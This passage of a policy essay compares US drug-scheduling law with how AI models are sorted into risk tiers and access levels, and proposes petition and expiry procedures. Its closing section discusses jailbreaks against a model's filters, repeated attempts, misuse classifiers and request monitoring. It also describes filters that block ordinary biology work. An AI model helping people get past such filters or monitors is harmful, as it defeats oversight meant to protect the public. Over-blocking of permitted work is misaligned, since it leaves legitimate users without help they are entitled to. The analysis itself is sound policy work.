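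A scientific panel of independent experts can push in the other direction. Under Article 90, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model, but again it need not act, and Article 90 sets no deadline.

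Nobody else has a formal way to raise a classification. A hospital that fears attacks could send its evidence to the panel but couldn't require the panel to act. A company that builds products on another company's model can complain that the provider has broken the Act, but that complaint is about the provider's conduct, not the model's classification. A provider has two months to challenge a Commission decision about its own model in the EU's courts. Other people must usually show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is at least as hard as meeting the injury test that kept Jon Gettman's marijuana case out of an American court.

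The class is also too broad to settle most disputes about company tiers. A model that OpenAI rates High and one that it rates Critical would probably both be in it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models define their own finer tiers, so nobody can use Article 52 to argue that a model belongs in a higher tier.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test for them and respond. The law itself does not classify models by danger. Developers must review their framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

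With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

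A member of the public can report an incident to the same office but cannot ask it to review a rating. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general has one way to challenge a bad classification, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could be liable if it knew its model had crossed a threshold and denied it, but not if it made a reasonable judgment in good faith that turned out to be wrong.

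New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and like that law, it leaves the rating to the company. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

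These duties apply to whatever document the company uses to comply. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it could weaken the policy without necessarily changing the text the state enforces.

| | Who can ask for a stricter tier | Who can ask for a looser one | Who must answer | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug schedules | Any interested party | Any interested party | DEA | A "reasonable" time |
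| EU systemic-risk class | The scientific panel | The provider | The Commission, which can decline to reassess | No fixed date |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No procedure | No procedure | Nobody | No date |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers | No procedure for outsiders | No procedure for outsiders | Nobody | No date |

The gaps hurt people who want a stricter tier more than they hurt the companies. A company can loosen a tier by rewriting its own threshold. Biologists whose work the filters block can't do that, though complaints from paying customers have some effect.

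### A petition procedure for AI

Drug law's best feature here is that anyone with an interest can ask for a change in either direction and get a reasoned answer. Its worst is that the answer can take twenty years. An AI version could keep the open door and add fixed dates:

1. Anyone may file a petition for a stricter or looser tier. It names the model, its version and the threshold, and gives evidence that the company has not already answered.
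2. By day 7, a public regulator decides whether the evidence, if correct, could change the rating.
3. By day 21, the company replies in writing and states what standard of proof it used.
4. By day 45, evaluators with employee-like access check the disputed facts and run any further tests.
5. By day 60, the regulator decides and publishes its reasons.
6. Either side may appeal to an independent tribunal. (American federal courts would still demand a concrete injury, so they cannot be the only appeal.)

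The bar in step 2 has to be low for people who want a stricter tier. A drug petitioner can cite decades of published research on the same molecule, but an outsider can normally test only the public version of a model, with its filters on. Someone seeking a stricter AI tier should have to raise a serious doubt, and the company should then have to produce the evidence that settles it.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic would have made a good first case. METR published its view 113 days after July 15, and Anthropic was not required to reply formally. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had to explain within three weeks of a petition why the July models fell short. A regulator would have ruled on that point, regardless of what the company expected of later models.

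Sixty days is extremely fast by the DEA's standards and may still be too slow. Anthropic published its safety report for Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1. A petition filed two weeks after the earlier report would have produced a ruling on a model that already had a successor. A ruling should therefore apply to later versions until the company shows that they differ in a relevant way.

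Missed deadlines also need a consequence, or the 60-day limit will become as loose as DEA's "reasonable period." If the regulator is late deciding a petition for a stricter tier that has passed step 2, the stronger safeguards could apply until it decides. A missed deadline should not loosen a tier automatically, because an understaffed regulator would then end up loosening controls by accident. Someone waiting for a looser tier could instead ask the tribunal to order a decision. This difference is unfair to users with a legitimate need, who would bear more of the burden of delay. It also gives anyone with a plausible objection some power over a release, so the regulator would have to apply step 2 carefully.

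A company could use that power to slow down a competitor by filing against its model through a think tank it funds. Rivals should still be allowed to file, since they know better than almost anyone what such a model can do. But they should have to disclose who paid for the petition, and the regulator should judge their evidence as it would anyone else's. A developer with a large legal budget could also keep asking for a looser tier until it got one. Article 52's requirement of new reasons is a good remedy for this, but its six-month wait is too long for a model that may have a successor in ten weeks.

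The evaluators are harder to protect from influence. Few organisations can do this work, and METR already does it for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Working unpaid removes the financial conflict of interest, but an evaluator that annoys a company may still be denied access next time. The regulator should choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers. It should also hear from both sides, which the DEA did not do at its 2026 marijuana hearing.

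Secret evidence is the most serious problem. Nearly all the science in a drug case is public, but the decisive evidence in an AI case may be a transcript in which a model gives good advice on making a weapon, which nobody should publish. A petition that describes a working way around a filter can also be dangerous to publish, so petitioners would need a confidential way to file.

Much of the secrecy has a different purpose, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material, but a reader who doubts those conclusions cannot check them. A second opinion would be useful because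 METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A regulator could restrict weapons details to cleared evaluators but let the petitioner's experts read trade secrets under a confidentiality order, as American courts often do in patent cases. For the weapons details, Britain offers a partial solution. Its special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who represent people in national security cases. They can see and challenge the closed evidence but normally cannot discuss it with the client afterwards, so a client who could explain the evidence may never get the chance. A biologist petitioning for a looser tier could likewise lose because of a test result that the biologist could have shown to be harmless.

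## Emergency orders, whole-class bans and the speed of new models

Drug regulators have long faced products that change faster than anyone can evaluate them. An underground chemist who alters one part of a controlled molecule can have a new drug on sale well before the FDA finishes studying it. Congress responded in 1984 by letting the DEA schedule a drug first and evaluate it afterwards, and in 2025 by permanently banning thousands of chemicals at once, most of them untested.

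### The emergency power

DEA can put a substance in Schedule I by temporary order if it finds this necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Under section 811(h) of the U.S. Code, it has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. It can skip what the drug does in the body, how much scientists know about it, and whether people become dependent on it. Those questions take longest because they need laboratory work. For the three factors it must consider, DEA can use police seizures, calls to poison centres and death records.

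Before issuing an emergency order, DEA must give 30 days' notice and consider any comments from HHS, but it doesn't need an HHS evaluation or a hearing. The statute also rules out court review of the order, but in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court accepted that a criminal defendant can challenge the order as a defence.

An emergency order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it by up to one year only while it is working on permanent scheduling. The original limits were one year for the order and six months for the extension, and Congress doubled both in 2012. Between March 2011 and January 2020, DEA used emergency orders to control 74 synthetic drugs, 17 of them similar to fentanyl, according to the Congressional Research Service.

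Some of these orders turned out to be mistakes, and DEA reversed them. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) describes two relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, that DEA scheduled in 1985 largely because of their chemical structure. DEA lifted the controls in 1986 after finding no evidence of abuse potential. The stimulant TFMPP went into Schedule I in September 2002 and came out in March 2004, because HHS did not recommend controlling it.

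DEA can only place a drug in Schedule I when it issues a temporary order, so it applies its strictest controls when it knows least about the drug. Britain's milder temporary orders last up to a year and make it a crime to supply the drug, but not simply to possess it. That seems a better way to handle uncertainty, because a mistaken order does less damage while it lasts.

### Banning drugs that nobody has made

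Even emergency orders were too slow to keep up with new versions of fentanyl, because each time the DEA scheduled one, chemists could make another. Prosecutors could use a 1986 law that treats close copies of controlled drugs as if they were in Schedule I, but they had to prove to each new jury that the copy resembled the original in both structure and effect. Juries reached inconsistent results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025).

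On February 6, 2018, DEA issued a temporary order for a whole class of chemicals, which it called fentanyl-related substances. The class covers any chemical not already on a schedule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five listed changes to the molecule. One of the changes replaces a particular ring of atoms with a different ring. The class includes chemicals that nobody has made or sold. DEA told GAO that it had based the definition on one Britain has used since 1986. Fentanyl itself stayed in Schedule II.

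Simple changes to fentanyl could produce as many as 4,800 related drugs, according to an estimate in *The Overdose Crisis* (2021), a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing transcript.

DEA needed an HHS evaluation to make the order permanent by the ordinary route. It asked for one on February 4, 2020, two days before the order was due to expire. FDA concluded that it could not evaluate the class as a whole. Throckmorton (2021), in *The Overdose Crisis*, told Congress on FDA's behalf that the class was too big, that data existed on fewer than 30 members, and that some of those did not activate the opioid receptor through which fentanyl works. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) suggests that legislation may be the only way to schedule so large a class permanently.

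Congress extended the temporary order ten times, first on the day it was due to expire and once for only three weeks. The first extension, in the *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act*, also ordered the GAO study, but Congress did not make later extensions depend on any finding about the drugs. DEA could have kept the order going for three years at most, but with the extensions it lasted more than seven. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act put the class in Schedule I permanently.

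### The members nobody tested

By March 2021 HHS had evaluated 15 members of the class, and all 15 were opioids with a high potential for abuse. This is weaker support for the ban than it seems, because DEA had chosen the 15 from substances that forensic laboratories had identified, mostly in drugs seized by police. Dealers sell drugs that work, so we can infer little from the results about the thousands of members that no dealer has tried.

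The FDA's wider set of about 25 substances gave more mixed results. One looked as if it would block the opioid receptor, as the overdose treatment naloxone does, according to testimony quoted in a letter from Senator Booker's office. If the class has 4,800 members, testing even 30 would cover only one in 160.

Structure is a useful guide to what a drug does, but small changes can matter a lot. Carfentanil is fentanyl with six extra atoms, and it is 100 times as potent. Naloxone closely resembles oxycodone, an addictive painkiller, yet it reverses opioid overdoses. GAO also counted 31 relatives of fentanyl that would have fallen into the class if DEA had not already scheduled them by name. Five of them are in Schedule II because they have a medical use, including remifentanil, which relieves pain during surgery. Drug companies look for useful molecules, so the rate is probably lower than one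 in six among the substances in the class, but these five drugs are still a good reason not to assume that those substances are useless.

HHS and DEA disagreed about how to define the class. HHS officials told GAO that a definition including a drug's effect in the body would catch fewer harmless substances. DEA replied that nobody would then know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. In 2012, Congress had used both chemical structure and effect to define its ban on synthetic versions of marijuana's active ingredient.

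The agencies eventually agreed on a compromise that would ban the class by structure but allow quick exceptions for individual drugs. HHS would look mainly at a drug's effect on the opioid receptor. If the drug turned out to have little or no potential for abuse, the Justice Department would have 90 days to move it to a lower schedule or remove it from the schedules.

The HALT Act has no quick process for removing harmless fentanyl-related substances from Schedule I, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes. A scientist who finds one has to use the ordinary process, and the evaluation that leads to its removal may be the first anyone has done on it. The Act does make research easier, because scientists with certain federal funding who are already registered to study drugs in Schedule I or II can start work on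 another within 30 days of notifying DEA.

DEA defends the ordinary process by noting that it has released drugs before, including naloxone in 1974. But even Unimed, which had an approved product and a commercial reason to press its case, waited four years for a lighter schedule. A chemical that exists only in a university laboratory has no such backer. Leaving out an exit for members of the class that HHS had found to be less dangerous looks like a mistake, because the police would still have kept their power over every untested member. Human Rights Watch (2021) published a coalition letter objecting that, without such a finding, prosecutors could bring charges over a substance with no potential for abuse.

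### Did the class ban work?

Westlake (2025) told Congress in *Combatting Existing and Emerging Drug Threats* that class-wide scheduling was a proven way to stop new fentanyl relatives from appearing. Police encountered fewer of the relatives that DEA had not scheduled individually, but GAO did not establish why. China banned a similar class in May 2019, which could explain some of the fall.

Federal courts sentenced two people for trafficking in drugs covered by the class order in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for trafficking in fentanyl itself. The small number of class-order cases could mean that the ban deterred chemists, as supporters can argue, or that it was hardly needed, as critics can argue, so sentencing figures can't settle the dispute.

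Chemists could also turn to nitazenes, powerful opioids that the class ban does not cover because their structure differs from fentanyl's. DEA had to issue emergency orders for one nitazene in 2020 and seven more in 2022. A 2019 bill would have avoided this by banning drugs that activate the opioid receptor, whatever their structure. But morphine also activates it, so the definition would have needed exceptions for medicines.

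Treating several drugs as a group can also obscure the evidence about each one. In July 2026, the reform group Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP, 2026) objected to a DEA notice that grouped an experimental opioid called SR-17018 with three other substances. SSDP argued that the deaths DEA cited mainly involved one of the others, and that many people who discuss SR-17018 online describe using it to get off fentanyl or heroin. Online accounts are weak evidence that a drug is safe, but they are a good reason to ask for separate evidence on each drug, especially when there are only four.

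### Kratom and xylazine

Public pressure can stop an emergency order, even though the law gives the public no formal role in issuing one. On August 31, 2016, DEA announced it would put two chemicals from the kratom plant, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine, in Schedule I. It could have signed the order a month later. But kratom users protested outside the White House, more than 140,000 people signed a petition, and members of Congress from both parties complained. DEA withdrew the plan in October and asked for public comments and an FDA evaluation. Two years later, HHS decided against scheduling the chemicals.

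Nobody could organise a similar protest for most fentanyl-related substances, because those substances don't exist and so have no users. In the same way, paying customers complained when Anthropic's filters blocked ordinary biology, but nobody outside the company would notice the loss of an ability they had never been able to use.

Since then, companies have started selling tablets and drinks with concentrated 7-hydroxymitragynine, a strong opioid that kratom leaves contain only in tiny amounts. In July 2025, FDA recommended scheduling the concentrated products and said it was not targeting the leaf. DEA would still have to propose a rule and take comments before scheduling them. In August, Florida used its own emergency power against the concentrated products.

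The federal emergency power was of little use against xylazine, which vets use to sedate horses and cattle. GAO warns that mixing it with fentanyl can kill because the medicine that reverses an opioid overdose has no effect on xylazine. An emergency order would have put xylazine in Schedule I, where vets could not have prescribed it. DEA therefore used the ordinary process, and the request spent three years with FDA. Meanwhile, dealers in Philadelphia began switching to medetomidine, another animal sedative. A temporary version of Schedule III would have let DEA act against dealers without taking xylazine away from vets.

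### Computing power as a class definition

A training-compute threshold, much like DEA's definition of the fentanyl class, is quick to apply but will misclassify some models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26.

Developers can estimate the total training computation before they start. For a standard language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, over the European limit and under the American one.

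DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European limit and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. Yet DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama 3.1, which is over the limit, on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

The limit also gets less accurate with age. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would halve four and a half times in three years, so matching the performance of a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026.

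The same amount of compute can also indicate different levels of risk in different fields. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. A biology model can be dangerous at a far smaller size because none of its capacity is used for unrelated skills such as writing essays or debugging programs.

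In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to respond to 98 statements about AI thresholds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Some experts liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others thought that developers could game them and that they would quickly stop working. Both sides widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. Most of the experts answered before the release of DeepSeek-V3 and later reasoning models, which gave them more reason to doubt compute thresholds.

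The European Commission can change the EU's limit without a new law. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

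It is not obvious whether the limit should be raised or lowered. Better methods let developers build more dangerous models with the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. But by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, and many of those are now ordinary. Raising the limit would let the regulator concentrate on the newest models, but it would miss small ones that have become dangerous. The Commission can partly avoid this choice by individually designating dangerous models below the limit.

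A roughly drawn class does less harm in AI regulation than in drug law, for two reasons. A company whose large model is harmless can say so in its first notice to the Commission, whereas Congress left that kind of exemption out of the HALT Act. And if the Commission disagrees, the company has to test the model and report on it, but can still sell it. A mistake would do much more harm under the Future of Life Institute's proposal to ban training above 10^27 operations.

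Regulators also have less need for rough classes in AI than in drug control. The DEA doesn't know who the next underground chemist is, but only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and a law can require them to give notice and submit their models for testing. A compute threshold is most useful for deciding which models to test first.

### Evaluations and release dates

Testing an AI model is much faster than evaluating a drug, but new models arrive much faster than new evidence about some of their risks.

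| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| FDA's evaluation of xylazine | About 3 years |
| HHS's evaluations of 15 fentanyl-related substances | 9 to 23 months |
| Notice before a temporary scheduling order | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI's confirmation that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | 25 days |
| METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for one review | 10 business days |
| Time between the safety reports for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | About 10 weeks |

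If evaluating each model took as long as the xylazine case, Anthropic could release about 15 successors before finishing the first evaluation. The tests of Astra's hacking ability fitted easily between releases, but Anthropic's biology laboratory trial did not. Faster paperwork would not have shortened the trial much, because people need time to learn and carry out laboratory work.

A provisional tier for one model may therefore stop mattering before anyone has the evidence to confirm or lift it. The obvious solution is to apply the tier to the model's successors too, assuming that related models have similar abilities. The DEA made the same assumption about related molecules. The assumption is safer for AI, because a successor is usually at least as capable as the model before it, whereas a small change to fentanyl can make the drug harmless.

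But if the time limit restarts with every release, the tier never expires. Anthropic was still presuming danger with Mythos 5, thirteen months after it first did so with Claude Opus 4. The time limit should run from the first model the company presumed dangerous.

### When a provisional tier should expire

The fentanyl order's expiry date had little effect because Congress kept pushing it back. If Congress had let the order lapse, thousands of chemicals would have left Schedule I on the same day. Prosecutors would still have had the 1986 law on close copies, but at the 2021 hearing one member of Congress warned that the drugs would be "street legal". Few politicians would risk that during an overdose crisis. A tier will usually be renewed if the only alternative is to end it completely.

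An automatic expiry date creates a further problem if an AI company sets the tier itself. DEA wants to keep a drug under control, so an expiry date gives it a reason to finish its work. But a company that would rather relax its safeguards would gain by leaving its tests unfinished if the safeguards lapsed automatically. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared specify how often to evaluate models, as Anterola and colleagues note, but a schedule doesn't help if a company can test on time and still leave the main question open.

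An expiry date should therefore change what someone has to prove, and leave the safeguards in place until they have proved it. The rules could work like this:

1. **At the start**, reasonable doubt about a model is enough for a provisional tier. The company names the ability in question and the test result that would settle it.
2. **After 90 days**, the company publishes the tests it has run since then. To renew the tier, it must show that the doubt remains and that further tests are under way. To lift it, the company must produce the result it named at the start, and outside evaluators must check it.
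3. **After a year**, counted from the first model, doubt is no longer enough. The company has to estimate the risk, state how much risk is acceptable, and set a permanent tier on that basis.
4. **At any time**, a model that passes the named test can leave the tier within 30 days, even if related models stay in it.

Ninety days is long enough for tests like the ones OpenAI ran on Astra, and it is close to the interval between releases. A year is long enough for many trials with human participants. If a regulator imposed the tier, the regulator would have to renew it, and the company could ask a tribunal to end the tier if the regulator had done no work on it. The DEA must meet a similar condition to extend a temporary order for a third year.

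The third rule would be hardest to apply in biology, where nobody can run the decisive experiment and the company's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is could be badly wrong. The company might well keep every safeguard, but it would have to state that estimate, and biologists who had lost access for a year could then dispute it.

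## One substance in two schedules, one model with two levels of access

Congress put every fentanyl-related substance in Schedule I because it defined the class by chemical structure alone. But drug law can also put a single molecule in two schedules, depending on the product it is in and who is handling it. This has settled several disputes by letting patients get their medicine while the police keep their powers over the street drug. AI companies now do something similar with their most dangerous models, which most customers can use only with filters on.

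### GHB and synthetic THC

GHB is a sedative that became notorious in the 1990s because rapists slipped it into people's drinks. It also helps people with narcolepsy, some of whom suddenly lose control of their muscles when they laugh. Under a law Congress passed in 2000, GHB went into Schedule I, but any GHB medicine the FDA approved would go into Schedule III. The FDA approved the first one, Xyrem, in 2002. Anyone who sells Xyrem on the street can still face Schedule I penalties, so in effect the lighter schedule applies only when the drug is supplied legally to patients.

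The manufacturer sent its American orders through one central pharmacy, which kept a register of patients and their doctors. In 2009 Wang and colleagues, some of whom had ties to the manufacturer, counted five reports of diversion (legal supply going to illegal use) among about 600,000 bottles. That is an excellent record, but Xyrem was easy to guard because people who want GHB illegally can make it from an industrial solvent and have little reason to steal it from a pharmacy.

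THC's legal position is even odder. Every row below is about the same molecule, delta-9-THC. Marinol and Syndros contain a synthetic version called dronabinol.

| Where the THC is | Schedule |
|---|---|
| Synthetic THC in bulk | I |
| Syndros, an approved liquid medicine | II |
| Marinol, an approved capsule | III |
| Marijuana under a state medical licence | III, since April 2026 |
| Marijuana that a shop sells for recreation | I |

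A capsule can be in a lighter schedule than its active ingredient because it limits what people can do with the drug. Marinol's sesame oil, for example, makes the THC awkward to smoke or inject. But the legal definition has to describe the product closely enough to exclude everything else, and that can make it too narrow. Marinol's entry specified sesame oil and a soft gelatin capsule, so in 2010 DEA proposed new wording to cover generic versions in hard capsules.

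### The marijuana order of April 2026

The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), an order that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed, split marijuana in a similar way. From April 28, it moved FDA-approved marijuana products and any marijuana under a state medical licence to Schedule III. Recreational marijuana, unlicensed crops and the raw material for future medicines stayed in Schedule I.

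Blanche relied on the treaty power, which lets the Attorney General pick the schedule he considers most appropriate for meeting the treaty obligation. That treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, allows cannabis only for medical and scientific purposes. Blanche gave this limit as his reason for leaving recreational marijuana out.

DEA had used the same power in 2018 to put Epidiolex in Schedule V. But Epidiolex is one medicine with a fixed composition, and FDA had reviewed its trials. The 2026 order covers a huge range of products that FDA has never approved.

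Much of the order adapts federal rules to the states' systems. A patient can buy marijuana with whatever certificate state law requires, whereas an FDA-approved marijuana product in the same schedule needs an ordinary prescription that states the strength, quantity and directions. State rules on security and disposal replace the federal ones. The treaty requires a government agency to buy the harvest, so the grower sets a nominal price, and DEA buys the crop and immediately sells it back for the same price plus a fee.

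Opponents have a reasonable case against the procedure under the 1977 ruling that limited the treaty power, because Blanche wrote that there were "several legally viable scheduling options". The order's answer is that HHS had already supplied the evaluation the ruling requires. But HHS recommended Schedule III for all marijuana, so the case for keeping recreational marijuana in Schedule I depends entirely on the treaty.

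Rescheduling also leaves a conflict with food and drug law. Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026) explains that selling a drug FDA has not approved is still illegal, and that FDA holds that THC can't lawfully go into food or dietary supplements. A dispensary could follow every DEA rule and still break another federal law with each sale. The law firm expects FDA to keep tolerating this, partly because the agency would have to ask the Justice Department to bring any case.

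The order has survived so far. On September 9 the appeals court refused to suspend it while the opponents' lawsuit continues (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The court held only that a drug-testing association and a pharmaceutical company had not met the "stringent requirements" for a stay, and did not rule on whether the order is lawful. In November the opponents filed a brief calling the order an "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*).

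### Which marijuana is medical?

The DEA registered its first dispensaries on October 30, more than 900 in seven states, according to ABC News' *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses* (2026). Nearly 7,000 other marijuana businesses had applied. Six of the seven states allow marijuana only for medical use, which makes the medical supply easy to identify. In many other states, one shop serves both patients and recreational customers, so the same product could be in Schedule III when a patient buys it and in Schedule I when a recreational customer does.

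DEA told registered businesses and applicants to "establish compliant supply chains" by November 29 (Roberts, 2026, *First DEA medical marijuana registrations issued*). Companies filed three lawsuits against DEA's rescheduling restrictions. DEA replied that its guidance had "changed nothing" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*). Three Republican-led states supported the companies, arguing that the restrictions would harm patients and state programmes (Angell, 2026, *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge*).

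On November 25 the court temporarily blocked DEA from enforcing the restrictions, according to *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* (Angell, 2026). *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline. What California Operators Need to Know* (Gilmore, 2026) adds that the pause helps businesses that applied on time but does not cover DEA's show-cause orders, which require a business to argue why DEA should not refuse or revoke its registration.

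DEA is therefore fighting both opponents who think the order is too lenient and companies that think its conditions are too strict. Much of the argument used to be about whether marijuana is a medicine and is now about which marijuana counts as medical.

A split schedule can work only if someone can tell the legal product from the illegal one. Xyrem comes in a labelled bottle from a single source. Licensed marijuana can be chemically identical to unlicensed marijuana, so inspectors have to rely on state-required records of plants, harvests and sales. California is trying to make the two supplies easier to separate. Under the state Department of Cannabis Control's guidance, *Federal rescheduling resources*, a shop can ask to separate its medical retail licence from its recreational one, but must keep operating under its current licence until the department approves.

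The people who control access also need to face penalties for misusing it. A doctor who writes false prescriptions can lose their medical licence, and DEA's rules make the pharmacist responsible too, so the system doesn't rely on the doctor alone. The order gives dispensaries a similar incentive, because their federal registration lapses automatically if the state suspends or revokes the licence it depends on.

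Finally, somebody has to look for diversion. If a dispensary buys 100 kilograms of marijuana, records sales of 80 and has 5 on its shelves, an inspector knows that 15 are missing. This method won't catch a patient who buys marijuana lawfully and resells it, because the dispensary's records still balance.

### Fable, Mythos and Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Like the June versions, they are one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Everyone else gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards in those two fields.

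OpenAI gives some accounts more access to Astra than others. It planned to release the model broadly but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and later extend it to members of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. It also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. The benchmark results OpenAI published in September came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so ordinary customers get a version that is less useful for hacking than the one tested.

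Neither company can rely on professional licences, because security researchers don't need one. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, asked individuals to verify their identity and let companies apply for whole teams. An identity check makes a ban harder to evade, but it doesn't reveal what someone plans to do with the model. An applicant's work is better evidence of that. For example, a company that maintains a web browser has an obvious use for a model that finds flaws in browsers. OpenAI's September plan did not explain how the company would choose the testers, so a rejected applicant could not have cited a standard in it.

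| | Xyrem | State-licensed marijuana | Restricted AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to recognise the legal supply | Labelled bottle | Licences and records | Permissions on the account |
| Who controls access | Doctor and pharmacy | Doctor, dispensary and state | The AI company |
| How to spot diversion | Missing bottles | Gaps in the inventory | Unusual requests |

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can spot diversion much more easily than a pharmacist can. The pharmacist never sees what happens to a medicine after the patient goes home, while the company can monitor every request and stop a suspicious task halfway through. If an employee of a vetted firm sells a login to a criminal, the change in requests may reveal the sale. But the company can't track the model's answers after delivering them. Once Mythos has written a working attack for a software maintainer, anyone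 who steals the file can use it.

Drug law also divides the work among people with different interests. A manufacturer makes the drug, a doctor decides who needs it, and a pharmacist can refuse to supply it. Anthropic and OpenAI fill all three roles for their own models, and they make money from each customer they approve.

### A proposal for three levels of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers, which national AI safety institutes or similar bodies would administer instead of the companies.

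| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Can people download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| 2: Exploration | Research and development | Users who face stricter checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
| 3: Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | No |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.)

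The regulator would rate a system separately for capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The overall tier is the highest of the four:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

A tutoring program with moderate abilities would be in Tier 1 for its use and Tier 2 for its capability. If it can also work for long periods with authority to act on a student's accounts, its autonomy puts the whole program in Tier 3. A developer can't get a lower tier by declaring a harmless purpose.

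Taking the highest rating avoids the problem with averaging, but it poorly suits one model offered at two levels of access. Fable and Mythos have the same underlying abilities, so a literal reading of the capability rating would put both in Tier 3. Only vetted organisations could then use Fable, although most of its users want help with ordinary work and its filters block much of the dangerous work. Toh and Jain let a good safety record widen access within a tier, but not move a system to a lower one. This is like scheduling a drug by its molecule, whatever product contains it. The regulator could fix this by rating Fable with its filters on as a separate product, as long as people can't remove the filters.

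Toh and Jain also define the ideal breadth of access mathematically as the widest access that keeps expected risk below a limit. Wider access weakens control, which raises the risk, so more dangerous systems get narrower access. They don't say how to measure the risk or what the limit should be, so a regulator would face the same difficulty as a company trying to set an expected-harm threshold.

### Filters and gatekeepers can fail

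A filter is less dependable than a capsule because people can get past it by rewording their requests. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests for prohibited cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

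The real risk should be lower. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that look for misuse, and it can investigate an account that keeps trying. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, so attempts are not independent. But an attacker needs only one method that works and can share it with others, while a patient who finds a way to misuse a capsule still has to get more capsules.

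Stricter filters would also stop more legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, including for defenders. The monitor for unauthorised behaviour can interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

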